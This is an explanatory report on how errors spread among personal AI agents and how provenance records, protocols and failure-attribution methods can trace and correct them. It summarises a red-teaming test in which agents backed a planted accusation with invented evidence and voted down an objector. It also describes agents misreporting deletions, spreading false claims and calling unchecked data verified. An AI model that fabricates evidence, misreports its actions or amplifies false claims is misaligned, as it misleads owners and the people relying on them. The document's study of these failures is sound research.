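A live network is harder to control than six agents answering trivia, but much closer to how people use personal agents. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents each acted for a person. A timer started every agent every few minutes, and the agents could message each other, post in a forum, and vote on posts. They ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class versions, and had built up weeks of history and reputations before testing began.

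In one test, an agent posted a false claim, planted by the testers, that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The posting agent's owner had neither written nor approved the post. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Other agents supported the claim with invented details, including a false report that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. One agent objected that the thread was "a vibes-based witch hunt", and its objection received more downvotes than upvotes.

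The vote against the objector is the most worrying of these results. Votes on this platform affect an agent's reputation, and agents with low scores lose access to some tools. If objectors are voted down often enough, agents that correct popular errors will have lower reputations than agents that agree with them, and may lose tools as a result. Tomašev and colleagues' proposal to reward checkers that side with the majority would have the same weakness.

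The 299 comments include the objection, so not all of them support the claim, and Microsoft Research does not report how many agents supported it. Leaving out the original poster, 41 agents wrote 191 comments, an average of fewer than five each. More than half the agents on the platform did not comment, and they may have doubted the claim, ignored it or never seen it. The testers also prompted some of the early support, so it isn't clear how much of the invented evidence the agents would have produced by themselves.

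That makes the test a poor guide to how fast an honest mistake would spread. An accusation draws more comment than a launch date, and someone who doesn't know they have made a mistake won't campaign to spread it. Jamshidi's agents also spread false claims much more when somebody had planted them. The test does show that nothing on a fairly realistic platform made agents check a claim before supporting it, and the same would be true of an honest mistake that attracted attention.

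Some agents in the network learned to recognise and resist manipulation, so they may catch planted errors more readily than honest ones. One agent began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions said only to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts, and agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. In a different test, many agents accepted false confirmation from accounts that only looked independent, but a few refused. One of them wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", a rule that would also help with honest errors, such as a wrong launch date that several agents repeat.

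Most of this caution would not stop Ana's agent, because its message to Ben's agent is polite, asks for nothing private and comes from the right person. An agent that has learned from experience to look for attacks has no reason to question the message.

The manifesto spread in much the same way as the accusation, through posts that other agents read and repeated. This is encouraging, because corrections can spread this way too. But the agents that repeated the manifesto had not necessarily checked it any more carefully than the agents that joined in the accusation, and the good norm it contained spread because somebody happened to post it.

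### Help, warnings and a false arrest

The February study by Shapira and colleagues gives examples of agents that corrected each other and of agents that merely agreed, but it gives no count of either.

Ash's false report that a researcher's secret was gone continued to spread after it was corrected. Ash's owner, Chris, could still see the email in the mailbox, but the next day Ash published its own account of the episode on Moltbook. A day later, the researchers heard that an agent outside the lab had listed Ash among its "arrests" for having "accessed and deleted" the secret without authorisation. That agent presumably relied on Ash's post. It treated the deletion as fact and accused Ash of theft, although the researcher had asked for the deletion and it had never happened.

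Ash made a similar false report to another researcher, who objected to being named in a public post. Ash removed his name from its memory files and told him the record was gone, but the name was still in the conversation it was working from. A third researcher noticed when Ash mentioned knowing the researcher who had objected. People, not other agents, found both errors. One person looked in the mailbox, and the other compared two of Ash's statements.

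In a test after the two-week study had ended, Ash sent a damaging false claim about an invented person to its whole mailing list and beyond. It would also have posted the claim on Moltbook if its account there had not been suspended. Several people wrote within minutes to ask about the message. The study does not report whether any agent adopted the claim, so the test is evidence only that an agent will send such a claim. The test grew out of a more encouraging one, in which agents spontaneously shared what they knew and acted on it. Shapira and colleagues saw both benefit and risk in this behavior.

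In the clearest example of real correction, Doug, an agent that had learned to download research papers, explained its method to Mira, an agent on a differently configured machine. The instructions were wrong for Mira, which had no browser. Mira tried them anyway and noticed that the downloaded file was suspiciously small. The file was a web page asking visitors to prove they were human. Mira reported this, Doug suggested other methods, and one of them worked.

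Mira caught the error because it could test the instructions and notice that the file was small. If Doug had told it the wrong day for a meeting, Mira would have had no such sign of the error.

Doug and Mira did less well on a question neither of them could test. Both received an email claiming that an impostor controlled their owner's accounts, and both correctly rejected it as a trick. But they confirmed their judgement by asking the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts said to be compromised, and an impostor would have given the same answer. The two agents then compared notes, and one praised the other's agreement as "good redundancy", but it provided none because both had relied on the same account. The flaw in their check went unnoticed because their conclusion happened to be right.

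The advice one agent gives another can also reflect the adviser's owner more than the problem. At Every, an agent called Pip kept hitting an error in a channel for agents, and several others stepped in to talk it through. One of them, Klon, recommended breathing exercises, which its owner is fond of. Dan Shipper saw this as a sign of how closely agents come to resemble their owners, which he considers a strength. The resemblance can help correct errors, since agents that have absorbed different owners' knowledge may notice different mistakes, but it can also lead an agent to offer what its owner would say whether or not it applies.

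### An agent whose job is to check

If ordinary agents seldom check each other, an owner could assign one agent only to check the others, like the "boss" agent that Brandon Gell credits with making Anthropic's vending-machine business profitable. Gell compared the business before and after the boss agent was added, so any other change made around the same time could also explain the profit.

Even if the boss deserves the credit, it had an easier job than somebody checking Ana's messages. Anyone who has both prices can see that selling a drink for less than it cost is a bad plan. A boss can reject the plan without knowing anything the first agent doesn't, because its task is to ask whether the sale makes money. A checker with a list of what Ana allows could likewise catch a promise she never approved. But if the date in "The launch is on 14 March" were wrong, nothing in the message would show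 it.

The information a checker has therefore matters more than how capable it is. Suppose Ana's agent gives ten wrong answers in every hundred, and the checker caught 80% of wrong answers when she tested it. She would expect it to miss two of the ten. But if six of them come from old notes that the checker also relies on, it can catch only 80% of the other four, or about three, and seven would go out. Giving the checker the current plan would help Ana more than giving it a better model.

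Checking whether models contradict themselves can reveal errors without outside information. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. If two models each accept both, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers.

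The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Ana's date would be one of these. Her agent would agree that the launch is before April and deny that it is after, and so would every agent that got the date from her. The check can catch an agent that is guessing, but it passes one that answers consistently from an old note.

Disagreement between agents is more useful for catching errors than agreement. In Kohli's first test, the nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about one in 5,000 would have been. On the other 681 questions, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Checking every question on which at least one model dissented could therefore have caught about 250 of the majority's 280 mistakes, but it would have meant checking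 two-thirds of the questions. Sentences that people disagree about probably produce far more dissent than launch dates do.

A majority vote discards this signal. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the fifteen models had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3% of the time. If four agents have Ana's date from January, 14 March, and a fifth has opened the plan and found 18 April, the vote picks 14 March. A better rule would hold the message and ask Ana whenever any agent objects and can name a source, however many others agree. Under that rule, an objection citing the plan would have been enough to stop the March date before Ben's agent paid the deposit.

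## Recording what passes between agents with different owners

A rule that lets one sourced objection stop a message works only if agents can name their sources. When Carla asked Ben's and Dev's agents about the launch, each gave her a date without saying where it came from. She could have found out if each claim had carried a record of its source.

### What a record has to hold

Each record should describe a single claim rather than a whole message, because an agent may take a date from the current plan and a price from memory in the same email. The record should include the sender, the owner the sender acts for, the time, the source, any earlier message the claim is based on, whether the owner approved the claim, and when the claim expires.

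The record also needs to state how the agent got the information. An agent observes a fact if it opens the source to answer the current question, remembers it if it uses a saved note, infers it if it works it out from other facts, and relays it if somebody else told it. An agent that saves another agent's statement and repeats it a week later is still relaying it.

The table shows the completed record for four messages from the launch example, with invented dates. All four give the launch date as 14 March.

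| | Message A | Message B | Message C | Message D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Ben's agent | Dev's agent |
| Acting for | Ana | Ben | Ben | Dev |
| Recipient | Ben's agent | Dev's agent | Carla | Carla |
| Sent | 20 February | 20 February | 23 February | 23 February |
| Original source | Ana's note of 10 January | Ana's note of 10 January | Ana's note of 10 January | Ana's note of 10 January |
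| How known | Remembered | Relayed | Relayed | Relayed |
| Rests on | No earlier message | Message A | Message A | Message B |
| Owner approved | No | No | No | No |
| Expires | Not set | Not set | Not set | Not set |

Carla took C and D as two confirmations, but C rests on A, and D rests on A through B, so both lead back to one note. A program could follow these links and count sources instead of messages. It would report that there was only one source, that it was six weeks old, and that no agent had opened the plan. If Ana's agent had given its note a 30-day limit and sent the expiry date along, then on 20 February Ben's agent could have rejected the date as expired.

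Another field should record exactly what the claim is about. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for auditing figures in reports by financial-analyst agents, stores the exact passage behind each number and whether the agent copied or calculated it. It also stores the entity, measure and period the number is supposed to describe. For a launch date, the field would hold the product and the event. Recording these would expose an agent that copied a date from the wrong project.

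Ordinary activity logs leave most of this out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging every exchange between agents, with the time, both agents' identities, the task, the task that led to it, the permissions used and the outcome. The log has no field for the claim or its source, so each exchange that passed on Ana's wrong date would simply be marked "completed".

### Identifiers and traces

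Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different makers exchange work. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it standardises four things: an agent card, which describes an agent and how to reach it; a task, which is a unit of work; a message, which carries content; and an artifact, which is what a task produces. Messages and tasks have identifiers, and a context identifier groups related tasks. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the version current in September, whose specification had been frozen since about March.

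The identifiers can link an entry in Ana's log to Ben's entry for the same exchange. They also help detect accidental repeats, since A2A allows an agent to deliver the same notification twice. But the later message from Ben's agent to Dev's agent belongs to a different task, and nothing links it to Ana's answer unless Ben's agent adds a reference. Ghumare warns that the default setup keeps tasks in memory, so a restart erases these records.

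A2A is designed so that agents don't have to reveal their plans, tools or prompts to each other. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) concludes that real-world use will need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

Distributed tracing, which programmers use to follow one request through many programs, fills part of the gap. The request gets a trace ID, and each step records its own ID and that of the step that called it. An A2A extension from aion sends these IDs with every request, using headers standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Under the extension, servers are meant to match up their records in a shared logging system and not return trace data in their replies. That suits a company that runs all the agents, but four owners would first have to agree on a logging system they all trust.

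*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different extension, which does return the trace. The trace lists an agent's calls to tools and to other agents, and a called agent's trace can be included in the caller's. With this extension, Ben could have seen that Ana's agent searched its memory and never opened the plan.

Both extensions follow calls, but an agent can use a claim after the call that delivered it has ended. Ben's agent received the date on 20 February and answered Carla three days later, in a new request with a new trace ID. Nothing links that answer to Ana's message unless the agent saved the message's ID with the date.

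The W3C's PROV model, published in 2013, can describe the whole path, including the three-day gap. It defines entities (such as a note or a message), activities (such as answering a question), agents (people or programs) and the relations between them. In PROV's terms, Ana's agent acted on behalf of Ana, its answer used the January note and generated message A, and message B derives from message A. Because the terms are fixed, software from different makers can read the same record.

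PROV supplies a vocabulary but doesn't check what is recorded, so an agent could write a valid PROV description of a source it never opened. Even a complete record can be hard for a busy reader to understand. *LEDGER* (2026) reorganizes traces and PROV records around claims, so that a reviewer can start from a result and work back to its evidence.

### What a signature proves

To sign a message, the sender's software combines the text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. A signature on message A would prove that it came from Ana's agent and that nobody changed the date on the way, but not that the date was right when the agent signed it.

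A2A 1.0 specifies how to sign an agent card. Ghumare stresses that this protects the card from tampering but leaves the recipient to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The signature doesn't cover the messages that follow. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes a project that already signed its cards but could not prove that an exchange had happened with the claimed inputs. The project now signs a receipt for every message sent or received. Each receipt includes a hash of the message, a short fingerprint of the content that changes if anyone alters even one character. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026) adds that recipients should store the proof of origin with the message, since later investigators will need both.

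The messages in a chain can all be genuine and still not support its conclusion. *A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a program that checks for this problem. In the paper's example, a doctor opens a case, the doctor's agent orders a test, a laboratory's agent returns the result, and an insurer's agent receives the claim. The program hashes every event and every link between events, then combines the hashes into one that changes if any part does. After a dispute, it recomputes that final hash from the saved records and applies fixed rules to check that all the required events are present, belong to the same case and are in the right order. In a small test, it accepted two valid sets of records and rejected all 13 that the researchers had altered.

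Whether Ana's date of 14 March is accepted depends on the rules. A rule that required only an unbroken chain back to Ana's agent would allow it, because nothing in the chain is missing or altered. A rule that required a recent observation of the team's plan would exclude it, because no agent made one.

### Proof that an agent may act for its owner

South and colleagues propose giving each agent three tokens, which are signed digital documents. One identifies the owner, and another identifies the agent and can list its limitations. The owner signs the third, called the delegation token. It refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where to check whether the owner has withdrawn it. Ana's delegation token could let her agent answer questions about the launch until the end of April but not agree to prices.

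South and colleagues would base the limits mainly on resources, such as access to a named folder, because ordinary software can enforce those. The effect of a plain-language instruction not to reveal "sensitive data" depends on how a model interprets it. They suggest having a model translate the owner's wishes into exact rules for the owner to review.

For purchases, the Agent Payments Protocol provides mandates, which *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes as a way to delegate and verify authority. If Matt Robb's account is right, a buyer's agent that had asked Muse for something similar might have learned that he hadn't agreed to the pickup.

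A2A 1.0 also lets an agent pause a task until it gets permission. If the request came through another agent, that agent can pause its own task too and pass the question up the chain. According to Ghumare, the pause itself doesn't authorise anything, and a credential supplied for one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages. An approval obtained this way could be better evidence for the "owner approved" field than the agent's own claim.

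Many people skip all this and give the agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, argues that shared credentials make it impossible to hold the right party accountable. If Ana's agent logs in as Ana, the log shows her name whether she or the agent made the mistake. Companies can give each of their agents its own identity, but NIST considers consumer agents harder to handle because a business that deals with one has little control over how it identifies itself. Work on credentials that tie such agents to their users is at an early stage.

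NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative's aims include leadership in international standards bodies, support for open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. In the launch announcement, NIST also invited comments on a concept paper it had published on 5 February. Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. Comments closed on 2 April. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidance on protecting access tokens, and in October it published Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

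This work mostly covers who an agent is and what it may do, so a standard way to show that Ana's agent took its answer from a January note would have to come from other work.

### Labels and how paraphrase loses them

A label is a mark that stays attached to a piece of data when it is shared, so that recipients know how to treat it. For example, "unverified" could mean that nobody has checked the claim against its source, and "private" could mean that the agent must not send the data outside the team.

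Labels written into the text are easily lost when an agent summarises it. Ana's agent might write, "According to a January note that I haven't checked, the launch is on 14 March." Ben's agent could shorten this to "Launch: 14 March", which is all it needs to book a room, and Carla would never see the warning. A summary can also drop a privacy label and still reveal the secret. If a confidential memo reports that a caterer is close to bankruptcy, an agent might tell an outsider, "We'd avoid that caterer for anything after May." The outsider can probably guess the reason, even though the agent didn't quote the memo.

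The software around the agent can instead keep labels in a separate field that the model can't edit. But this software can't tell which parts of the context the model used. The cautious rule is to give each reply every label in the context, but then almost every reply soon ends up labeled. If one document in ten is private and the context holds 20 documents chosen at random, about 88% of replies will carry the private label (1 − 0.9²⁰). Owners would learn to ignore the label, as they do with approval prompts.

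So there also needs to be a way to remove labels. A program could remove "unverified" from a date if it finds the same date in the current plan, and an owner could approve a particular sentence for release. A smaller context also helps, because an agent that opens only the plan to answer a question about dates picks up only the plan's labels.

### Missing entries and invented sources

Even if all four owners keep logs, each log covers only one agent's side, so it's hard to know whether a log is complete. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under examination can't establish that nothing is missing. Signing doesn't change this, because Ana could hand over a log in which every entry is genuine but the memory search is left out.

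*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore tests how complete a log is by comparing it with a record that the agent doesn't write. Having several owners helps, because Ben's log contains message A whether or not Ana's does. Comparing the two logs would reveal a message missing from Ana's, but not a missing memory search, because the search took place entirely on Ana's side.

An agent may also make up its sources. If asked where it got the launch date, Ana's agent could answer "from the team's plan" because that is the most likely place to find one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, distinguishes three kinds of link between a claim and its source: those that software logged as the agent ran, those that a person or model inferred afterwards, and those that the agent declared. Only the logged links are safe from made-up citations. The software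 that runs Ana's agent can log that the agent opened the January note and not the plan, whatever the agent reports.

Software can log which files an agent opened, but not which one an answer came from. If Ana's agent had opened both the note and the plan, the log would list both, and somebody would have to judge which one produced "14 March". That would be easy here because the two files give different dates, but much harder for a summary of a month of email.

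Approval records have the same weakness, since agents often write their own. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* adds that even a complete record can't show the intent behind a confirmation. "Approved by Ana" may mean that she checked the date against the plan or that she clicked without reading.

None of the systems in the survey's comparison protected its traces against later changes, so readers had to trust whoever held the log. By September, Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026) had built such protection for A2A in *A2A-ForensicTrace*. Their software signs a hash of the finished trace, so any later change will show up. It relies on the capture software to record the trace accurately and can't detect anything left out before signing. An owner who controls the capture software could therefore omit things, which is a reason to let an independent provider run it.

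### Sharing less of the log

A full trace of Ana's agent might contain her salary, a colleague's illness and messages from other clients. She has good reasons not to send it to Carla, or to a caterer whose agent asked for a date.

Ana could share hashes instead. When her agent sends message A, it includes a hash of the January note and keeps the note private. If a dispute arises, Ana reveals the note, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that it is the same note. The other agents pass the hash along, so Carla would receive the same hash with both confirmations and see that the confirmations share a source, without reading the note.

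However, a short note is easy to guess from its hash. There are only 365 dates in a year, so a curious recipient could hash "The launch is on 1 January", then the same sentence with each other date, until one matched. To prevent this, Ana's agent should add a long random number to the note before hashing it, and reveal that number only with the note. Hashes also don't hide who contacted whom and when, which can be sensitive even if the messages aren't.

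South and colleagues point to credentials that let a person disclose only the facts an exchange requires. Li and colleagues propose that an agent with several roles keep separate identities, permissions and records for each, so that investigating one client's complaint doesn't have to expose another client's work.

Owners could also keep their logs sealed and open them only after a failure. A2A-CaseVerify is built for this, because it works from saved records when the original agents are no longer available. But sealed logs don't prevent errors, and they stay sealed if nobody notices one. Ana might also have deleted the note by the time Carla complains. The hash would then prove that something is missing, but it couldn't be used to recover it.

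Carla needed very little private information to avoid the mistake. The label "Remembered, from a note saved on 10 January" reveals almost nothing about Ana, and it would have given Ben's agent a reason to ask for a newer source before paying the deposit. Agents could send these few fields with every claim and keep the full trace for disputes.

### What records cost

Computing and checking hashes takes very little time. Alshammari and colleagues ran 240 exchanges between agents, half of them with a planted irregularity, such as an agent using an ability that its card didn't list. Their program flagged all 120 irregular exchanges and none of the others. The median check took 1.6 milliseconds, and a trace with 1,000 hashed items took about 31 milliseconds. The planted irregularities imitated attacks, so the test doesn't show that the program would find an old date.

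Dividing messages into claims and linking each claim to a source costs more, because it often takes another call to a model. If each of DigitalMe's 158 answers contained three claims, one training session would produce 474 records. An owner could save money by recording only claims that people are likely to act on, such as dates, prices and promises. But the agent would have to identify those claims, and it might miss a casual remark about the launch that somebody later acts on.

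Someone also has to pay for storage and decide when to delete old records. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, but an agent that answers questions about a product launch probably doesn't count as high-risk. Most owners will therefore keep records only if their software does so by default or the people they deal with insist.

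### Reputation scores instead of records

A score is much easier to share than a log and reveals less about the owner. Stephens and colleagues mention ERC-8004, an Ethereum proposal for public registries of agents' identities, reputations and validations, which agents from different organisations could consult before dealing with each other. Scores could also motivate owners to improve their agents. Li and colleagues expect reputation and possible income to give owners a more direct reason to improve an agent that serves clients than one that only assists its owner.

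But a score averages over past answers, and Carla needed to know whether this one was right. Ana's agent may have been right about everything else for months, and a 98% rating would have made its January date more convincing.

Scores also count only the errors that somebody notices. Suppose one agent is wrong 10% of the time, but its recipients usually can't check its answers and report only a fifth of its errors, so its record shows an error rate of 2%. Another agent is wrong 3% of the time and works with experts who catch every mistake, so its record shows 3%. The worse agent gets the better score because its recipients miss most of its errors. A new agent's score is even less reliable because, as with spot checks, a short run of good answers is weak evidence of accuracy.

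Blame can also fall on the wrong agent. Without the links between messages, Carla would probably lower the rating of Ben's agent because of the March date, and Ana's agent would keep its rating and its old note. Scoring agents fairly requires the same records that the scores are supposed to replace. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that agents can build a good reputation from easy tasks.

A score is more useful for deciding how much evidence to ask for. Ben's agent could accept a date from a highly rated agent without further evidence if the date is for a calendar entry that is easy to change. Before paying a deposit, it could require a record showing that some agent had opened the current plan, however good the sender's score.

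## Finding where an error began and correcting its copies

Ben's agent paid the deposit without asking for any such record, so someone now has to trace the failure from the booked venue back to the agent and the step where it began (attribution). They then have to follow the wrong date from that step and correct it for everyone who still has it.

### What counts as the beginning

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, and some of them do no harm. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that much later work uses. Take a failed run, replace one agent's action with a correct one, and let everything after it adjust. The original action was a decisive error if:

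Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Here τ is the original run, τ′ is the run with that one action corrected, and Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the origin of the failure.

The earliest decisive error came in February, when Ana's agent found the January note and answered without opening the plan. Saving the note was not an error, because the date was right at the time. Ben's agent also made a decisive error when it paid a deposit on a date with no recent source, since asking for one would have saved the booking too. Under the definition, the error by Ana's agent counts as the earliest only because it happened first. This is useful for deciding what to repair, but not for judging which agent was more careless.

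### Reading backwards, judging and replaying

The most natural method is to start from the visible damage and trace each piece of information back to its source. For the launch date, this leads from Carla's invitation back to the January note.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for where an error began. A model maps which steps used information from which others, then follows the map back from the final failure. It reviews the steps it has collected in chronological order and marks where an error entered, spread, changed or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating the same fruitless work. Finally, it takes at most four suspect steps and judges whether repairing each would have saved the run. Without the suspect steps from the backward search, it found the exact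 step responsible in only 1.7% of long runs, down from 32.8%.

A model can also judge the steps directly. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. The judge either read the whole trace at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly split the trace in half and chose the half that contained the mistake. A step-by-step judge would probably not flag Ana's agent, because "The launch is on 14 March" looks fine to anyone who hasn't seen the plan.

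Replay tests whether a suspected step caused an error. The software restores the system to just before that step, changes the step and lets the agents continue. For Ana's agent, this would mean going back to 20 February, making the agent open the plan and checking whether it then gives 18 April as the answer.

Agents behave differently from run to run, so one successful replay proves little. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) therefore ran each changed version five times and compared the results with five placebo replays, which repeated the agent's original action. The score is the success rate of the changed runs minus that of the placebo replays.

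In one case, an agent in a simulated shop failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 models that diagnosed the run proposed an email that led to success in all five replays, compared with one in five for the original. This gave them a score of 80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier and scored −60, because none of its replays succeeded, compared with three of five placebos.

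The placebo, a replay with no change, matters because many failed runs succeed on a second try. In one configuration that *MASIF* (2026) tested, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged. Without this comparison, a fix based on a wrong diagnosis could seem to work.

Across 62 failures, the best model in Canale and Soulis's test scored 51.3 points, though its lead over the others could be due to chance. Explaining a failure and preventing one were also different skills. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it saw the complete failed runs, but 30.6 when it had to step in as the same runs unfolded.

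### How often the search finds the right step

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and each expert was at first unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels. In 2025, the best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step. On the long runs of a hand-built team of agents, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%. That December, *DoVer* (2025) still reported only about 20% accuracy for the step with GPT-5 and improved instructions.

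Results in 2026 are much better. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran ten earlier methods alongside its own, which works back from the final result by following handoffs and repeated details, such as an unusual number. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program on labelled failures to rank the steps of a run. The table gives the best result from the *CoLFA* comparison for the first three tests and *RecordRoute*'s own result for the other two.

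| Test | Failed runs | Average steps per run | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built teams | 126 | 9 | 54.8% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | 58 | 52 | 36.2% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 156 | 23.6% |
| TraceElephant | 218 | 27 | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 | 6 | 90.9% |

The high figure for Who&When Pro was measured on planted errors. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers put one error into each successful run and kept the runs that then failed. A planted error may stand out more than a natural one. The same program found only 27.1% of the natural errors in TraceElephant, though it also had far fewer examples to learn from and more steps to choose between.

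On Who&When, Luo and colleagues gave the judges the right answer to the original task, which someone investigating a wrong launch date would not have. Liao and colleagues' method did not use the answer and still found 50.0% of the steps for automatically built teams and 32.8% for the hand-built one, so having the answer may help only modestly.

Asking a strong model to find the step where an error began can work about as well as using a special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 found the step in 39.3% of the hand-built team's runs, probably 11 of 28. Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a model with seven billion parameters. The classifier found the step in 47.6% of the shorter runs, compared with 14.3% for the model's own best answers.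 Models' internal activity therefore seems to contain more information about the failure than their answers do.

The agent that introduced an error is easier to identify than the step where the error began. In one test in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a GPT-4o judge named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built team's runs but the right step in only 6.9%. Naming the agent still helps with personal agents, because Carla then knows which owner to ask.

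Accuracy on these tests can also mislead. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that often failed by giving up. On three sets of runs, a rule that always blamed the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time without reading the runs. Replay could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures. In the rest, the agent had left something undone, and the label marked the point where it gave up. Ana's agent also failed by omission, since it never opened the plan.

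A system can explain convincingly how an error spread without having traced it correctly. The best set-up in *Fine-MFA* (2026) scored 84.9 out of 100 for whether the evidence supported its account of how an error had spread, but 2.9 for identifying the links between one event and the next. Someone trying to withdraw every copy of a wrong date needs those links more than a plausible explanation.

### Ninety-five failed runs

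In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between an error's origin and its visible symptom. They had Claude read 95 failed runs in full, 88 of them from Who&When, and record where each error entered, how it travelled and what might have stopped it.

The median run had five recorded hops between the error's origin and its symptom. Wang and colleagues count each reuse of the wrong information as a hop, even within one agent, so five hops don't necessarily mean that five agents passed on a claim. Errors commonly went from a wrong belief to a message and then to an action, just as Ana's date went from a note to a message to a deposit. In the Who&When runs, the error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 37 of those 88 runs, it entered before the step that human experts had labelled decisive, usually because a plan or list of facts already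 contained the wrong assumption.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), the evidence reached an agent but no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One checker noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms at those distances as verified.

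Detection alone did not help much either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run completely removed the false information. Typically, the agents changed their plan for the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Ben could make the same mistake by moving the venue booking without removing 14 March from his agent's memory.

Wang and colleagues also had Claude assess which controls would have detected each error and been able to act on it. An independent judge that read the unused evidence would have done so for 74% of the errors, and a clear statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, for 67%. Checking beliefs against the outside world would have done so for 43%, and recording the source of stored facts for 38%. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because in the others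 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or instruction again.

A judge, the most promising control on this list, would have missed Ana's error because it can only use evidence in the trace, and her agent never opened the plan. Checking the date against the plan would have caught the error, though that control reached fewer errors in the study.

These percentages are judgements about what would have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Nobody systematically checked Claude's records either, although Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the experts' label in 59% of the Who&When runs. None of the agents changed an outside system, so the study includes no cases where something like a deposit had to be recovered.

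Wang and colleagues also found a fault that the Who&When labels had obscured. In 26 of the hand-built team's 58 runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Of those 25 failures, 21 are labeled as the fault of an agent other than the coordinator.

### Errors passed on, corrected or introduced

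An investigator can't assume that every answer after a mistake is wrong. Ben's agent might open the plan and correct Ana's date. It might also receive the right date and replace it with a wrong one. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a method, IE-Prop, that treats these cases separately when it estimates whether a recipient's answer is wrong:

risk = σ(b + (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁)

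The score b reflects the recipient's signs of uncertainty, and r is the estimated chance that the sender was wrong. IE-Prop uses the sender's message and the recipient's reply to estimate two effects, δ₀ if the sender was right and δ₁ if it was wrong. A positive δ₁ suggests that the recipient passed on an error, while a negative δ₁ suggests that it corrected the error. A positive δ₀ suggests that the recipient turned a right answer into a wrong one. The function σ converts the total into a probability.

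In an invented example, b is −1, δ₀ is −1 and δ₁ is 2. The recipient's risk is about 25% if the sender has a 30% chance of being wrong, and about 67% if that chance is 90%. The method then uses the recipient's risk as r for the next recipient, and so on down the chain.

The predictions are useful but weak. The usual score is the chance that the method assigns a higher risk to a wrong answer than to a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. IE-Prop scored about 0.05 higher on average than a similar method that did not use the sender's message. In chains of four agents, tracking the risk across several hops raised the average score from 0.631 to 0.655.

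The tests used small Qwen models and questions with known answers. The effects are associations, so they don't prove that one agent caused another's mistake. IE-Prop needs the recipient's reply, so it can't stop a message before the recipient answers it. It could help someone decide which finished conversations to check first, much as REPA can help decide which agent should get extra evidence.

### Withdrawing what depends on a false claim

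Once Ana knows that the January note is wrong, she should ask everyone to withdraw only what depends on the false date. Deleting everything their agents learned from hers would also remove a lot of correct information.

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores the reasons for each of its beliefs and, when a belief changes, rechecks everything that depends on it. A reason can require the program to hold some beliefs and not hold others. A belief is "in" if at least one of its reasons is valid, and "out" otherwise.

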